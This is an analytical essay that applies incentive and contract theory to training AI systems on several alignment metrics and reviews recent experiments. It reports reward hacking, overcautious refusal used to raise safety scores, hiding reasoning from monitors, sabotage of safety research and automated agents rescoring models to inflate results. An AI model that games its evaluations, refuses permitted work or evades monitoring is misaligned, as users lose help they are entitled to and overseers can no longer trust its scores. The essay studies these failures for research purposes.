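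| Held-out measures | None directly; they reveal effort diversion and gaming | Data collection, and a useful signal left unrewarded | Good for detection: several field studies |
| Audits | Misrepresentation | Inspections and penalties | Good for detection, weak for deterrence |
| Rotating indicators | Gaming that takes time to learn | Poorer comparisons over time; possible loss of real work | Weak: field evidence on the costs, but no test of the benefit |
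| Expert judgement | Effort diversion and gaming | Favouritism and managers' time | Moderate: a field trial, with results that varied by manager |

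## Does multitask theory apply to an AI system in training?

The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model knows her contract and weighs what an hour of work earns against how tired it leaves her. A language model in training receives no pay. Instead, each round of scoring produces a slightly different model, as if the teacher were replaced after every lesson by a near-copy who drills her students a little more.

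### The assumptions compared

Each assumption about the teacher has at best a loose counterpart in training.

| Assumption | The teacher | A model in training |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost | Tiredness, boredom, lost free time | No known dislike of work; computing time costs the developer money |
| Risk aversion | The district must pay her more if her pay is uncertain | The algorithm usually maximizes the average score, so noise needs no compensation |
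| Unpaid work | She enjoys holding some debates | Whatever the model already did before this round of training |
| Limited attention | Hours in the week | Finite parameters, and finite length and computation per answer |
| Incentive strength | Dollars per point | The weight on a score, relative to other scores and to any penalty for change |

*Teaming Up with AI* (2026) disputes the entry on effort. It argues that AI agents do face an effort cost, the computing resources that good work uses up, and that training may lead them to absorb their provider's wish to economize. That could well happen if the score penalizes long answers. But the developer created that cost and can remove it, whereas a school district cannot remove teachers' tiredness.

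Without risk aversion, part of the case for weak incentives disappears. The remaining reason to keep incentives weak is that a bonus can displace unrewarded work. Whether this applies to a model depends on how rewarding one of its behaviours affects the others.

Let d₁ be the change in a rewarded behaviour from its starting level, and d₂ the change in an unrewarded one. Developers commonly penalize a model for moving far from its starting point. In a simple version, training maximizes

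αd₁ − (k/2)(d₁² + d₂² + 2c·d₁d₂)

where α is the reward rate, k is the strength of the penalty and c describes how the behaviours interfere. The solution is

d₁ = α / (k(1 − c²)) and d₂ = −c·d₁

If c is ½, each unit of rewarded behaviour displaces half a unit of the unrewarded behaviour, as in the teacher's example. If c is zero, the unrewarded behaviour does not change, however strong the reward.

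Tiredness makes c positive for almost any two jobs a person does. For a model, c could be positive because of limited capacity or because two goals directly conflict. Capacity is limited when, for example, a 200-word answer has room for more detail or more warnings about uncertainty, but not both. Goals conflict when a model can't tell a user that his proof is wrong and also give him the praise that would earn the highest rating. A longer answer or a larger model may solve the capacity problem, but it wouldn't remove the conflict.

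### Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when an AI system, which they call the robot, optimizes an incomplete goal indefinitely. Their model has four parts:

- A person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them.
- Resources are limited. A state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C also rises with every attribute, and each attribute has a lowest possible value.
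- She gives the robot a proxy that covers only J of the attributes, with J smaller than L, and rises with each of those.
- The robot keeps raising the proxy towards the highest feasible value.

They first prove that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to improve an attribute the proxy includes.

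That may be harmless if the lowest value is tolerable. Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited harm. For each utility level u, there is a set of states that satisfy the resource limit and give the person at least u. The condition is that every such set is compact, which here means that it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Then, however low u is, optimizing any proxy of this kind eventually leaves her with no more than u, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove the converse, that this guarantee holds only if the sets are compact. Roughly, the condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition.

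Their example has four attributes, but three are enough. Suppose a developer values an assistant's clarity (x), detail (y) and candour about what it doesn't know (z), so the developer's utility is U = x + y + z. The resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ + 2ᶻ ≤ 24. The proxy is x + y, and the assistant starts at (2, 2, 4).

| Candour | Clarity and detail (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 8.00 |
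| 3 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| 2 | 3.32 | 6.64 | 8.64 |
| 1 | 3.46 | 6.92 | 7.92 |
| 0 | 3.52 | 7.05 | 7.05 |
| −2 | 3.57 | 7.14 | 5.14 |
| −10 | 3.58 | 7.17 | −2.83 |

Giving up the first unit of candour adds 2 to the proxy and raises true utility. Reducing candour from −2 to −10, where the assistant actively misleads people, adds only 0.03 to the proxy, but an optimizer that maximizes only the proxy still makes the change.

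The argument depends heavily on the cost function. Because C rises with every attribute, misleading users a little more must always free some resources for clarity. If misleading them takes as many resources as saying nothing, the pressure stops at zero, where the system says nothing. The assumption that C rises with every attribute also rules out an omitted attribute that improves as a by-product of a measured one without using extra resources, as science scores did in the Indian trial.

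Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, points out that the theorem doesn't show that optimization will make anyone worse off, since the omitted attributes may not be able to fall far enough. If candour can't go below 2, the assistant ends at 8.64, better than where it began. Neth also objects that compactness excludes any utility function with a floor, although a bad proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

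Neth replaces compactness with a condition called Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is now above its minimum and every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the present. If the condition holds and the process settles, it settles somewhere worse than the start. In the example, Actual Balance holds if the floor for candour is 1, because the best the assistant can then do at the floor is 7.92. It fails if the floor is 2. This test is more useful to a developer, who can ask whether a model with no candour would be worse than the current one. But neither result shows how soon the decline begins.

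### Two remedies and their demands

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first remedy is to make the robot hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the example, however, holding candour at 4 leaves no room in the budget to improve clarity and detail, and utility stays at 8. It is also hard to make a system preserve attributes that nobody has listed.

The other remedy is for the person to review the results regularly and either issue a new proxy or switch the robot off. If the robot may raise the proxy in any way, it might destroy a great deal of candour for a tiny gain in clarity, so switching it off immediately gives the best guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot wastes nothing. The person can then safely reward the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good, as long as she reviews the results often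 enough for the robot's speed.

At the start of the example, a unit of resources does four times as much good when spent on clarity or detail as on candour, so x + y is the right proxy. At (3, 3, 3) all three are equal and utility reaches its maximum of 9, so she should stop.

Stopping like this doesn't always reach the best state, but combining the remedies does if utility and costs are well behaved. At each review, the proxy covers only the attributes where resources do the most good and those where they do the least, and the robot holds the rest constant. Neth objects that the person must then be able to measure every attribute and its effect on her utility, and if she could do that, she would hardly need a proxy. Neth more modestly suggests stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse. This requires less information, but the damage may be delayed or caused by something other than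 the robot.

### How this differs from the fixed wage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem depends on an unmeasured good that competes with measured ones, as does the case for paying the home remodeller a fixed wage. But any reward for speed ruined the remodeller's job at once, whereas in the theorem optimizing the proxy can help for a while.

The fixed wage also relied on the builder's willingness to do balanced work without a bonus. The robot in the theorem optimizes only the proxy, so without one it does nothing useful. A language model is somewhere in between, because if a developer leaves candour out of the reward and stops training early, the model keeps much of the candour it already had.

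Weak incentives need a different form in training. Halving every weight in the proxy does not change which state scores highest, so it does not protect candour if optimization runs to the end. To get the effect of a smaller bonus, the developer has to stop sooner or penalize change more heavily, which lowers α/k in the formula above.

### Objectives as incomplete contracts

A contract is incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every circumstance that matters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that AI objectives are incomplete for much the same reasons. Designers can't foresee everything, adding detail takes more work, and nobody yet knows how to express some goals in a form a system can learn from. An OpenAI system rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle around targets and never finish the race.

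A self-driving car can illustrate the multitask lesson. Speed is easy to reward, but making room for other drivers is hard to reward. The designer may have to reward speed less than seems ideal so that a cruder reward for cooperation still affects how the car drives.

They also note that an employee comes to the job with her own interests, while an AI system's goal comes from its designer, so in principle there is no conflict to manage. A conflict arises when the designer trains the system on a reward that differs from what people want.

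People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid for each box she carries across a room will walk around a vase in her path, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she breaks it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for boxes will knock the vase over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will have to draw on outside norms like these. Language models have an advantage over that robot, because their training text is full of human norms. But a model that can describe a norm won't necessarily follow it when something else earns more reward.

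### Contract theory applied to training

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to training more directly. They replace the cost of effort with a fixed budget of computation, and assume that the system behaves as if it gave each quality of its work this weight:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers the quality;
- (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

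Here wᵢ is the quality's value to the developer, rᵢ is its weight in the reward, and λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than the developer's real goal, drives behaviour. The term 1 − λ corresponds to the teacher's willingness to work unpaid. They prove that the system never puts more than the ideal amount of effort into an omitted quality, and that the overall result is always worse than the ideal.

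The loss can be small, though. Suppose each of three qualities adds value equal to the square root of the effort spent on it, and there are 3 units of effort to spend. The best split is one unit each, for a total value of 3. If the reward covers two of the qualities at full value and λ is ½, the omitted quality gets a third of a unit, but the total value falls only to 2.89. At λ = 0.9, it falls to 2.57.

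Wang and Huang also propose a "distortion index", the system's weight on a quality divided by the developer's. They claim that a measured quality gets too little effort whenever its index is below 1. This doesn't follow, because measured qualities also receive the effort taken from omitted ones. If the reward in the example covers the two qualities at 0.9 of their value, each has an index of 0.95 but gets 1.32 units of effort, more than the ideal.

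The paper contains no experiments, and its warning about systems that use tools should be read with similar care. If every pair of tools can interact, 10 tools create at least 55 things to evaluate and 20 tools create at least 210. A developer who can run five checks per tool covers 50 of the 55, but only 100 of the 210. However, the number of checks is a poor guide to distortion, because even a single score would cause none if it rose with every quality in proportion to that quality's value.

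Other recent work studies systems that have finished training. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), researchers trained an agent to respond to its share of the payoff from mathematics problems. An algorithm acting as the principal then tried 21 possible shares over 3,000 rounds and learned to choose one close to the theoretical best. Contract theory can evidently describe a system trained to respond to contracts. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy can act on it, and proposes measuring whether it can instead of assuming so.

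Effort diversion can also continue after training. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an agent working in a firm. The agent values both the firm's expected profit and a proxy score from an unauthorised task. It diverts resources to that task because it values the score, not because it dislikes work.

### Proxy failure without intentions

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* that the same pressure operates in societies, animals and machines. They call the result proxy failure, meaning that a proxy diverges from the goal it stands for. The pressure arises when rewards or selection depend on the proxy and the system is complex enough to offer ways of raising the proxy without serving the goal.

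In Hanoi in 1902, French officials paid a bounty for each rat's tail. Soon tailless rats were running around the city, and some residents were breeding rats for their tails. The residents exploited the bounty deliberately, but exploiting a measure doesn't require intent. Females of some fish species prefer redder males, apparently because the pigment indicates health, and some males have evolved a different red pigment that may take fewer resources to produce. Training resembles the evolution of these fish more than the residents' behaviour, because it can favour whatever raises the score without any plan to deceive.

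John and colleagues don't claim that failure is inevitable. A firm whose internal targets drift too far from profit may go bankrupt, which limits the drift. Competition might limit drift at AI developers in the same way, but only in qualities that customers notice.

The journal published critical commentaries with the article. Pernu (2024), in *Proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control systems*, argues that the article lacks a fully general account, and that whether a proxy fails or succeeds depends on how broad a view one takes. One of John and colleagues' own examples supports this. An artificial sweetener defeats the purpose of the taste receptors that detect sugar, but it serves a person who wants sweetness without the calories. Flattery from an assistant could count as success for a user who wants encouragement and failure for a developer who wants accuracy. Another commentary argues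 that a diverse and changing set of proxies limits the damage, which is close to the usual argument for using several indicators.

### Is the problem worse or better for AI?

Training searches for ways to score well much more intensively than people do. Some Kenyan teachers needed a year to understand their prize formula, while a training run can try an enormous number of answers and reinforce any trick that scores well, so even slight errors in the reward may matter. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which reaching the final goal brings a large reward, M, followed by a very long wait. If the proxy reward also adds M/20 for each step spent at an intermediate stage, the best policy under the proxy is to stay there and never reach the goal.

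Copying a model increases the harm from a trick it learned in training, because every copy has the same tendency. By contrast, when a small share of Chicago's teachers helped pupils cheat, most classrooms were unaffected. A model's copies also can't be relied on to report one another, as an honest colleague might.

However, a developer can change a model's rewards without renegotiating a contract or compensating the model for extra risk. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield warn that a sufficiently advanced system might act to protect its existing reward, but school districts already face resistance from teachers when they change teachers' incentives.

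Developers can also test a model in ways that would be impossible with a person. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing how a system behaves with and without evaluation. A teacher would remember being observed earlier, but a developer can restart the same model for each trial and change one thing at a time. The comparison is informative only if the model can't tell when someone is evaluating it.

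In the best case, training good conduct on one task also improves it on others. Training a model to admit ignorance on questions with known answers might make it more candid on questions that nobody can check. In the formula, c would then be negative. At c = −½, each unit of rewarded candour would bring half a unit of unrewarded candour, and a stronger reward would increase both. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality can benefit a related omitted one, though they expect some neglect to remain if the relation is imperfect. But the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour, so bad habits could spread as easily as good ones. Theory can't determine the sign of c, which may differ from one pair of behaviours to the next.

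## What does the record predict for AI trained on several alignment metrics?

Where theory gives no answer, the record of schools, hospitals and universities suggests five predictions that are specific enough for an experiment to refute.

| Prediction | Basis in institutions | Counterpart in AI | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured qualities fall behind their earlier trend | British doctors' unrewarded care was below projection by the third year of payments | Qualities outside the reward improve less than they would have without it | Mixed |
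| The metrics that are cheapest to move rise first | The doctors improved most at recording smoking status | Models gain first on criteria they can meet by adding text or refusing requests | Supported |
| Scores gather just above release thresholds | Ambulance response times spiked at the eight-minute limit | Released models narrowly pass the tests required for release | Untested |
| A metric's link to its goal weakens once someone rewards it | Courty and Marschke's before-and-after test found this in a public-sector organization | A high score becomes weaker evidence of good behaviour | Supported |
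| Developers end up deciding on the few metrics that all models share | Students rating two managers used only the measures common to both divisions | Developers compare models on common benchmarks and overlook tests specific to one model | Untested |

The grades refer only to experiments on AI systems. Most of these experiments are recent, use small models and rely on other models as judges, so even a grade of "supported" is provisional.

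### Several graders for one quality

Training can exploit a reward model's mistakes, so that the score rises while the outputs get worse. Researchers call this overoptimization. One safeguard is to train several reward models and combine their scores. The early experiments with this safeguard used reward models that all graded the same quality.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, a 2023 paper, compared ways of combining scores from several reward models. If three reward models give one answer 6, 6 and 0, and another 3, 3 and 3, the first answer has the higher average, but the second has the higher minimum. When a quarter of the training labels were wrong, picking the answer with the highest average from a large number still led to overoptimization, while picking the one with the highest minimum did not. When the researchers trained a model on the scores, they also needed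 a small penalty for moving away from the starting model to prevent overoptimization.

Using the lowest score from several reward models protects against a trick only if at least one model isn't fooled. *Helping or Herding* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but didn't eliminate it, because all the reward models made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members had differed from the start of training. Averaging several essay marks that coaching could raise had the same weakness of shared errors. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes later attempts to make the reward models more diverse, or to merge them to save computation.

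### Do unmeasured qualities fall behind?

More recent experiments reward many qualities at once through rubrics, which are weighted checklists written for each question. A language model marks each criterion as met or not, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria the answer meets.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used rubrics to train a small open model on thousands of medical and science questions. The rubrics they analysed averaged about 26 criteria per question. One model graded the answers during training, and three stronger models from different companies served as a held-out panel of graders.

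In the medical run with the more accurate training grader, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 percent of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4 percent when it did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics did measure correctness to some extent. About 9 percent of their weight covered avoiding errors or unwanted content, while about 90 percent rewarded answers for including something. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims and more wrong claims, which doesn't by itself show that a larger share of its claims were wrong. The judges may also have marked long answers down on every scale. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only once in each setting, but the panel preferred the original model in all four of their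 main runs.

Unrewarded behaviour can also get worse without any competition for space or computation, apparently because bad habits learned on one task can spread to others. Anthropic researchers reported in November 2025 that a model which had learned to exploit flaws in coding tests also began to misbehave in ways that had never been rewarded, including attempts to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training then improved its conduct in chat-style tests, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent. The spread largely stopped when the researchers told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in that setting.

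### Automated researchers and their side effects

Developers have begun to use AI systems to design the training of other AI systems. The same scores then measure both the trained model and the system that chose how to train it. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) described an agent that lowered measured rates of failures such as sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

A larger study came in August. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure the procedure was:

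1. Five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, reading one another's results.
2. An agent proposed a training method, and a monitor checked its code for forbidden shortcuts.
3. The agent trained a small model for about 30 minutes.
4. A separate program scored the model on three to five benchmarks and rejected it if its general abilities had clearly fallen.
5. The researchers tested the leading methods on a benchmark that the agents had never seen.

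They then ran Petri, an audit tool in which one model invents multi-turn scenarios and a judge scores the worst behaviour in each conversation.

The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the method chosen for the audits beat it on almost all of them. This is good evidence against the fear that training on visible scores improves only those scores. According to Anthropic's summary, the automated researchers closed 85 percent of the safety gap on deception, against 20 percent for human researchers. That comparison is biased toward the automated researchers, since the humans couldn't test and revise their ideas and the winning method was the best of roughly 150.

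The hidden benchmark is little help in detecting neglect, though, because Chen and colleagues deliberately chose one that tested the same kind of failure in a new setting. It could catch a method that had merely memorized the style of the visible benchmarks, but it couldn't show whether other qualities had got worse. A developer would need to measure those qualities as well.

Three such measures served as checks on ability. General knowledge held steady or improved in eight of the ten runs, but accuracy in following precise instructions fell in all ten, by 9.5 to 12 points in five. Each fall was within its margin of error, but if the runs were independent and rises and falls equally likely, all ten would fall only about once in 1,000 times. The runs shared test questions and some starting models, so the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still a poor explanation.

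The agents could have caused other side effects that nobody recorded. Chen and colleagues measured only knowledge, arithmetic and instruction-following, and say their methods may have harmed other abilities.

Two further runs used larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and scored ten safety qualities at once. These mostly improved together. In the 32-billion run, 116 of 340 submissions improved all ten, although 135 of the 340 made the model more willing to give harmful help. The main conflict was between the safety qualities as a group and willingness to answer harmless requests.

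The experiments give mixed support to the prediction that unmeasured qualities will be neglected. Closely related unmeasured behaviour often improves, while correctness and precise instruction-following can suffer. None of the experiments compared its results with an earlier trend, as Doran and colleagues did for doctors. Developers could run a better test than Doran and colleagues could, because they can copy a model and continue training both copies, adding the new alignment rewards to only one. The prediction would be wrong if unrewarded qualities, chosen in advance, improved as much in the copy with the new rewards as in the other.

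### Do the cheapest metrics rise first?

In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment, answers met 42.5 percent of the "include this" criteria, up from 27.6 percent, and 49.6 percent of the criteria for avoiding errors and unwanted content, down from 51.6 percent. Adding a disclaimer or another relevant fact is presumably easier than checking that every claim is true. But the "include this" criteria also carried ten times as much weight, so this result alone can't separate the effect of being easier to meet from the effect of a higher reward.

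Adding up criteria lets easy gains offset a serious failure. Suppose a medical answer earns 4 points for the critical advice, telling the patient to go to hospital at once, and 1 point for each of six minor criteria. An answer that gives this advice and meets one minor criterion scores 5 out of 10, while one that omits the advice but meets all six minor criteria scores 6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies this problem and examines a remedy that gives credit for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them. England's bundle of eight diabetes checks works the same way.

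Chen and colleagues guarded against easy gains by measuring how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed, then taking the geometric mean across benchmarks, which multiplies scores instead of adding them. In one sycophancy run that allowed only simple training methods, the best method closed 41 percent of the gap on a test of feedback but 1.5 percent on a test about people's personal conflicts. The ordinary average is 21 percent, while the geometric mean is about 8 percent. With a free choice of methods, the agents closed 68 and 33 percent. The personal-conflict test was harder to improve on, but the scoring rule gave the agents a reason to keep working on it.

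The easiest way for a model to look safe is to refuse more requests. In the 32-billion run, the submission with the highest combined safety score, 48.0, failed the check on needless refusals. The best acceptable submission scored 21.6. Of the 73 rejected submissions, 69 failed that check. A smaller experiment on disguised harmful requests produced models that complied with as few as 6 percent of harmless requests.

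These results support the prediction about which metrics rise most, but they are weaker evidence about which rise first. Researchers could also easily label a metric easy to improve only after seeing its score rise. A fair test would measure the difficulty of improving each metric beforehand, by training separate copies of a model on each metric alone and counting the steps each copy needs for a given gain. The researchers would then train one copy on all the metrics with equal weights. The prediction would fail if the order in which the scores rose were unrelated to those step counts.

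### Do scores gather at the threshold?

The check on refusals worked much like a pass mark. The model that judged the audits also rated needless refusal from 1 to 10, and a submission failed if the entire 95 percent interval around its average was above a set limit. The winner in the 32-billion run averaged 1.047, and its interval started exactly at the limit of 1.024. In the 72-billion run, the winner's interval started at 1.004, and the limit was 1.005. The rule on instruction-following allowed a fall of roughly 11 to 13 points, and five of the ten winning methods fell by most of that amount.

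This pattern can arise without cheating. If safety scores rise as a model refuses more, the highest-scoring permitted submission will usually refuse about as much as the rules allow.

This kind of rule also gives developers an incentive to test less, because noisier measurements make it easier to show that nothing has got worse. The 32-billion run used 548 audit conversations for each submission. With a quarter as many, the margins of error would roughly double, and a submission could average about 1.08 and still pass. Requiring the whole interval to lie below the line would reverse that incentive.

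These are internal checks in a research project, so the prediction about release thresholds remains untested. To test it, researchers could collect the scores of every candidate a developer considered for release, including the ones it dropped, and look for a bunch just above the threshold and a gap just below. Scores on a similar evaluation with no threshold would show what the distribution normally looks like. A smooth distribution on both evaluations would count against the prediction.

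Companies can also move the threshold. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approach certain danger levels. If a company can relax a limit as a model nears it, the company has less need to keep the model's score below that limit. Looking for scores bunched just below the limit would not detect this.

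### Does a rewarded score lose its link to the goal?

Mahmoud and colleagues repeated their training with a cheaper, less accurate grader. The scores it gave kept rising after the panel's had levelled off. At regular intervals they took the criteria that the grader had newly marked as met and measured the share that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the more accurate grader it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

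The grader's mistakes were mostly ordinary. It gave credit when an answer met half of a two-part criterion, only implied the required point, or was merely on the right topic. Training produced more answers that benefited from these mistakes. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weaker grader lost a quarter of its improvement between step 200 and step 450, while the other model kept improving.

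The evidence supports the prediction, but the damage depends heavily on how good the grader is. The evidence is also not quite Courty and Marschke's test, which would require comparing the metric's scores with an independent assessment of the same answers, both before and after training. If the two were as closely correlated after training as before, the prediction would fail for that metric. As in the hospital example, researchers would need to allow for the answers becoming more alike.

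Consulting a held-out panel at every stage is expensive, but Mahmoud and colleagues found a cheaper warning sign. They gave the model the rubric, let it write answers, and then calculated how likely it would have been to write those answers without seeing the rubric. This likelihood correlated with the panel's scores at 0.91 to 0.97 within each run and peaked at about the same time. A developer could use it to decide when to stop training, provided that the model is not rewarded for it.

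*Rubric Dropout* (2026) also keeps a stronger judge out of training and, every 20 steps, compares that judge's scores with the training judge's on unfamiliar questions. Its remedy is to hide a random selection of criteria at each step. This resembles Ederer and colleagues' coin toss, but that worked because the teacher disliked risk. If all criteria carry equal weight and training always drops the same number, the average reward is the same as with the full rubric. An algorithm that maximizes only the average reward has no new incentive to balance its efforts, so any benefit must come from how the model learns.

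*MetaRubric* (2026) instead revises the criteria during training in response to the model's errors, which is closer to rotating indicators.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is an especially useful held-out measure because it can reveal bad intentions that don't show in the answer. In 2025 Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized signs of misbehaviour in the reasoning during training. The signs became rarer, but some of the misbehaviour continued, so the reasoning became less informative.

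OpenAI said in September 2026 that its graders do not see the reasoning during training. It had earlier found that graders had accidentally scored the reasoning in some of the training for recent models. It presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with its analysis. The accident shows how easily a measure meant to be kept out of the reward can end up in it. Keeping it out may not be enough, because a monitor has little to check if a model stops writing its reasoning down. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that some safety researchers think OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text.

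Cheating can make even a carefully designed score nearly meaningless. In June 2026 METR, an independent evaluator, tried to measure the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. The model exploited flaws in the tests more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same set-up.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated task length | 95 percent interval |
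|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR didn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. They concern ability rather than alignment, and they don't show that OpenAI had rewarded this score. But two developers could use the same recorded answers from the same model and report results more than 20 times apart.

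METR was partly reassured that the cheating was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But it said it could become more worried if later models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A falling rate of detected cheating is therefore ambiguous, like a fall in a hospital's reported patient-safety incidents.

Chen and colleagues found signs of cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4 percent) by their automated researchers. In 26 of these, the agent had scored the same model again to get a higher score by chance. Taking the best of five equally noisy scores raises the reported score by about 1.2 standard deviations of the noise on average, without improving the model. Only one flagged attempt reached the top three on its leaderboard. The 2.4 percent is a minimum, since the monitor may have missed better-concealed cheating.

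### Which metrics decide a release?

Developers have good reason to like common benchmarks, which let them compare a new model with its predecessors and rivals. A test built around one model's peculiar failures doesn't allow that comparison. If decision-makers behave like the students who rated RadWear and WorkWear, tests specific to one model will appear in the safety report but have little effect on the decision.

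The available cases are mixed on whether people favor shared metrics when they judge AI models. When METR couldn't trust its own measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, it relied partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, but it also considered incidents that OpenAI had reported from its internal use of the model. In 2026, OpenAI paused internal use of another model because of incidents during long tasks, then turned the observed failures into new tests. Information specific to one model therefore mattered in both cases. But a pause after a visible failure doesn't show that people use special tests when results are only slightly worse than usual. In the scorecard experiments, too, participants gave more attention to unique measures when a division had plainly missed its targets.

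Researchers could test this prediction cheaply by adapting Lipe and Salterio's experiment. They would give reports on two fictional models to people who make release decisions. Each report would include results from benchmarks common to both models and from tests specific to that model. The common and specific results would vary independently and by equally important amounts. The prediction fails if the specific results affect the decisions as much as the common ones.

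### Is it still worth using several metrics?

In *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2022), Rachel Thomas and David Uminsky argued that optimizing a metric too hard encourages gaming and neglect of the long term. They still recommended using several metrics, because they thought several would give a fuller picture and be harder to game than one. They also recommended outside audits, qualitative accounts and involving the people the system affects.

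The best experimental evidence for using several benchmarks comes from Chen and colleagues. They had a team of agents work on prompt injection, where a model follows instructions hidden in the material it is processing, and scored the team on only one benchmark. The winning method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks it hadn't trained for, it closed 2.0 percent of one gap and widened the other by 11.9 percent. Three more teams each worked on a single benchmark of disguised harmful requests, and their gains hardly carried over to the others. Improvements did generalize with three to five benchmarks.

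New metrics can also cover failures that the old ones missed. OpenAI says that improving its model's scores on tests derived from real incidents led to safer behaviour in deployment.

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics had about 26 criteria per question and still left out much of what made an answer good. More criteria of the same kind would probably have made the answers even longer. Eisenstein and colleagues' graders were too similar to correct one another's errors. Chen and colleagues instead required each benchmark to differ from the rest in subject, source, scoring or how the model interacts with it, and their scoring rule gave no credit for neglecting any of them. Such differences between metrics seem to matter more than the number of metrics, though no experiment has varied them one at a time.

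Developers also choose how hard to optimize. Chen and colleagues audited methods from different points on two leaderboards. On deception, where a lower audit score is safer, the method near the bottom scored 8.1, the one at the tenth percentile 7.0, the one near the middle 5.4 and the one at the top 5.7. Reaching the middle therefore brought essentially all the improvement. On prompt injection, reaching the middle brought 5.3 of the 5.7 points between the bottom and the top. Four methods per failure are too few to show whether the benefit stops there, and the small models may have had little room left to improve. But if the pattern holds, a developer could stop well short of the highest score and lose very little safety. Stopping early would also leave less time for the kind of damage to omitted qualities that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem describes.

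In some runs, the audit also became a target. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version's combined audit score reached 65 percent, compared with 72 percent for the released version. Sonnet 5 had been working to raise this score, so the score can't serve as an independent check on the result.

A larger set of good scores may make such gaps harder to notice. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other AI systems detect, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't safe. The risk is greatest for work that nobody knows how to check reliably. Chen and colleagues chose failures that already had public benchmarks, so their success is weak evidence about failures that no one has written a test for yet.
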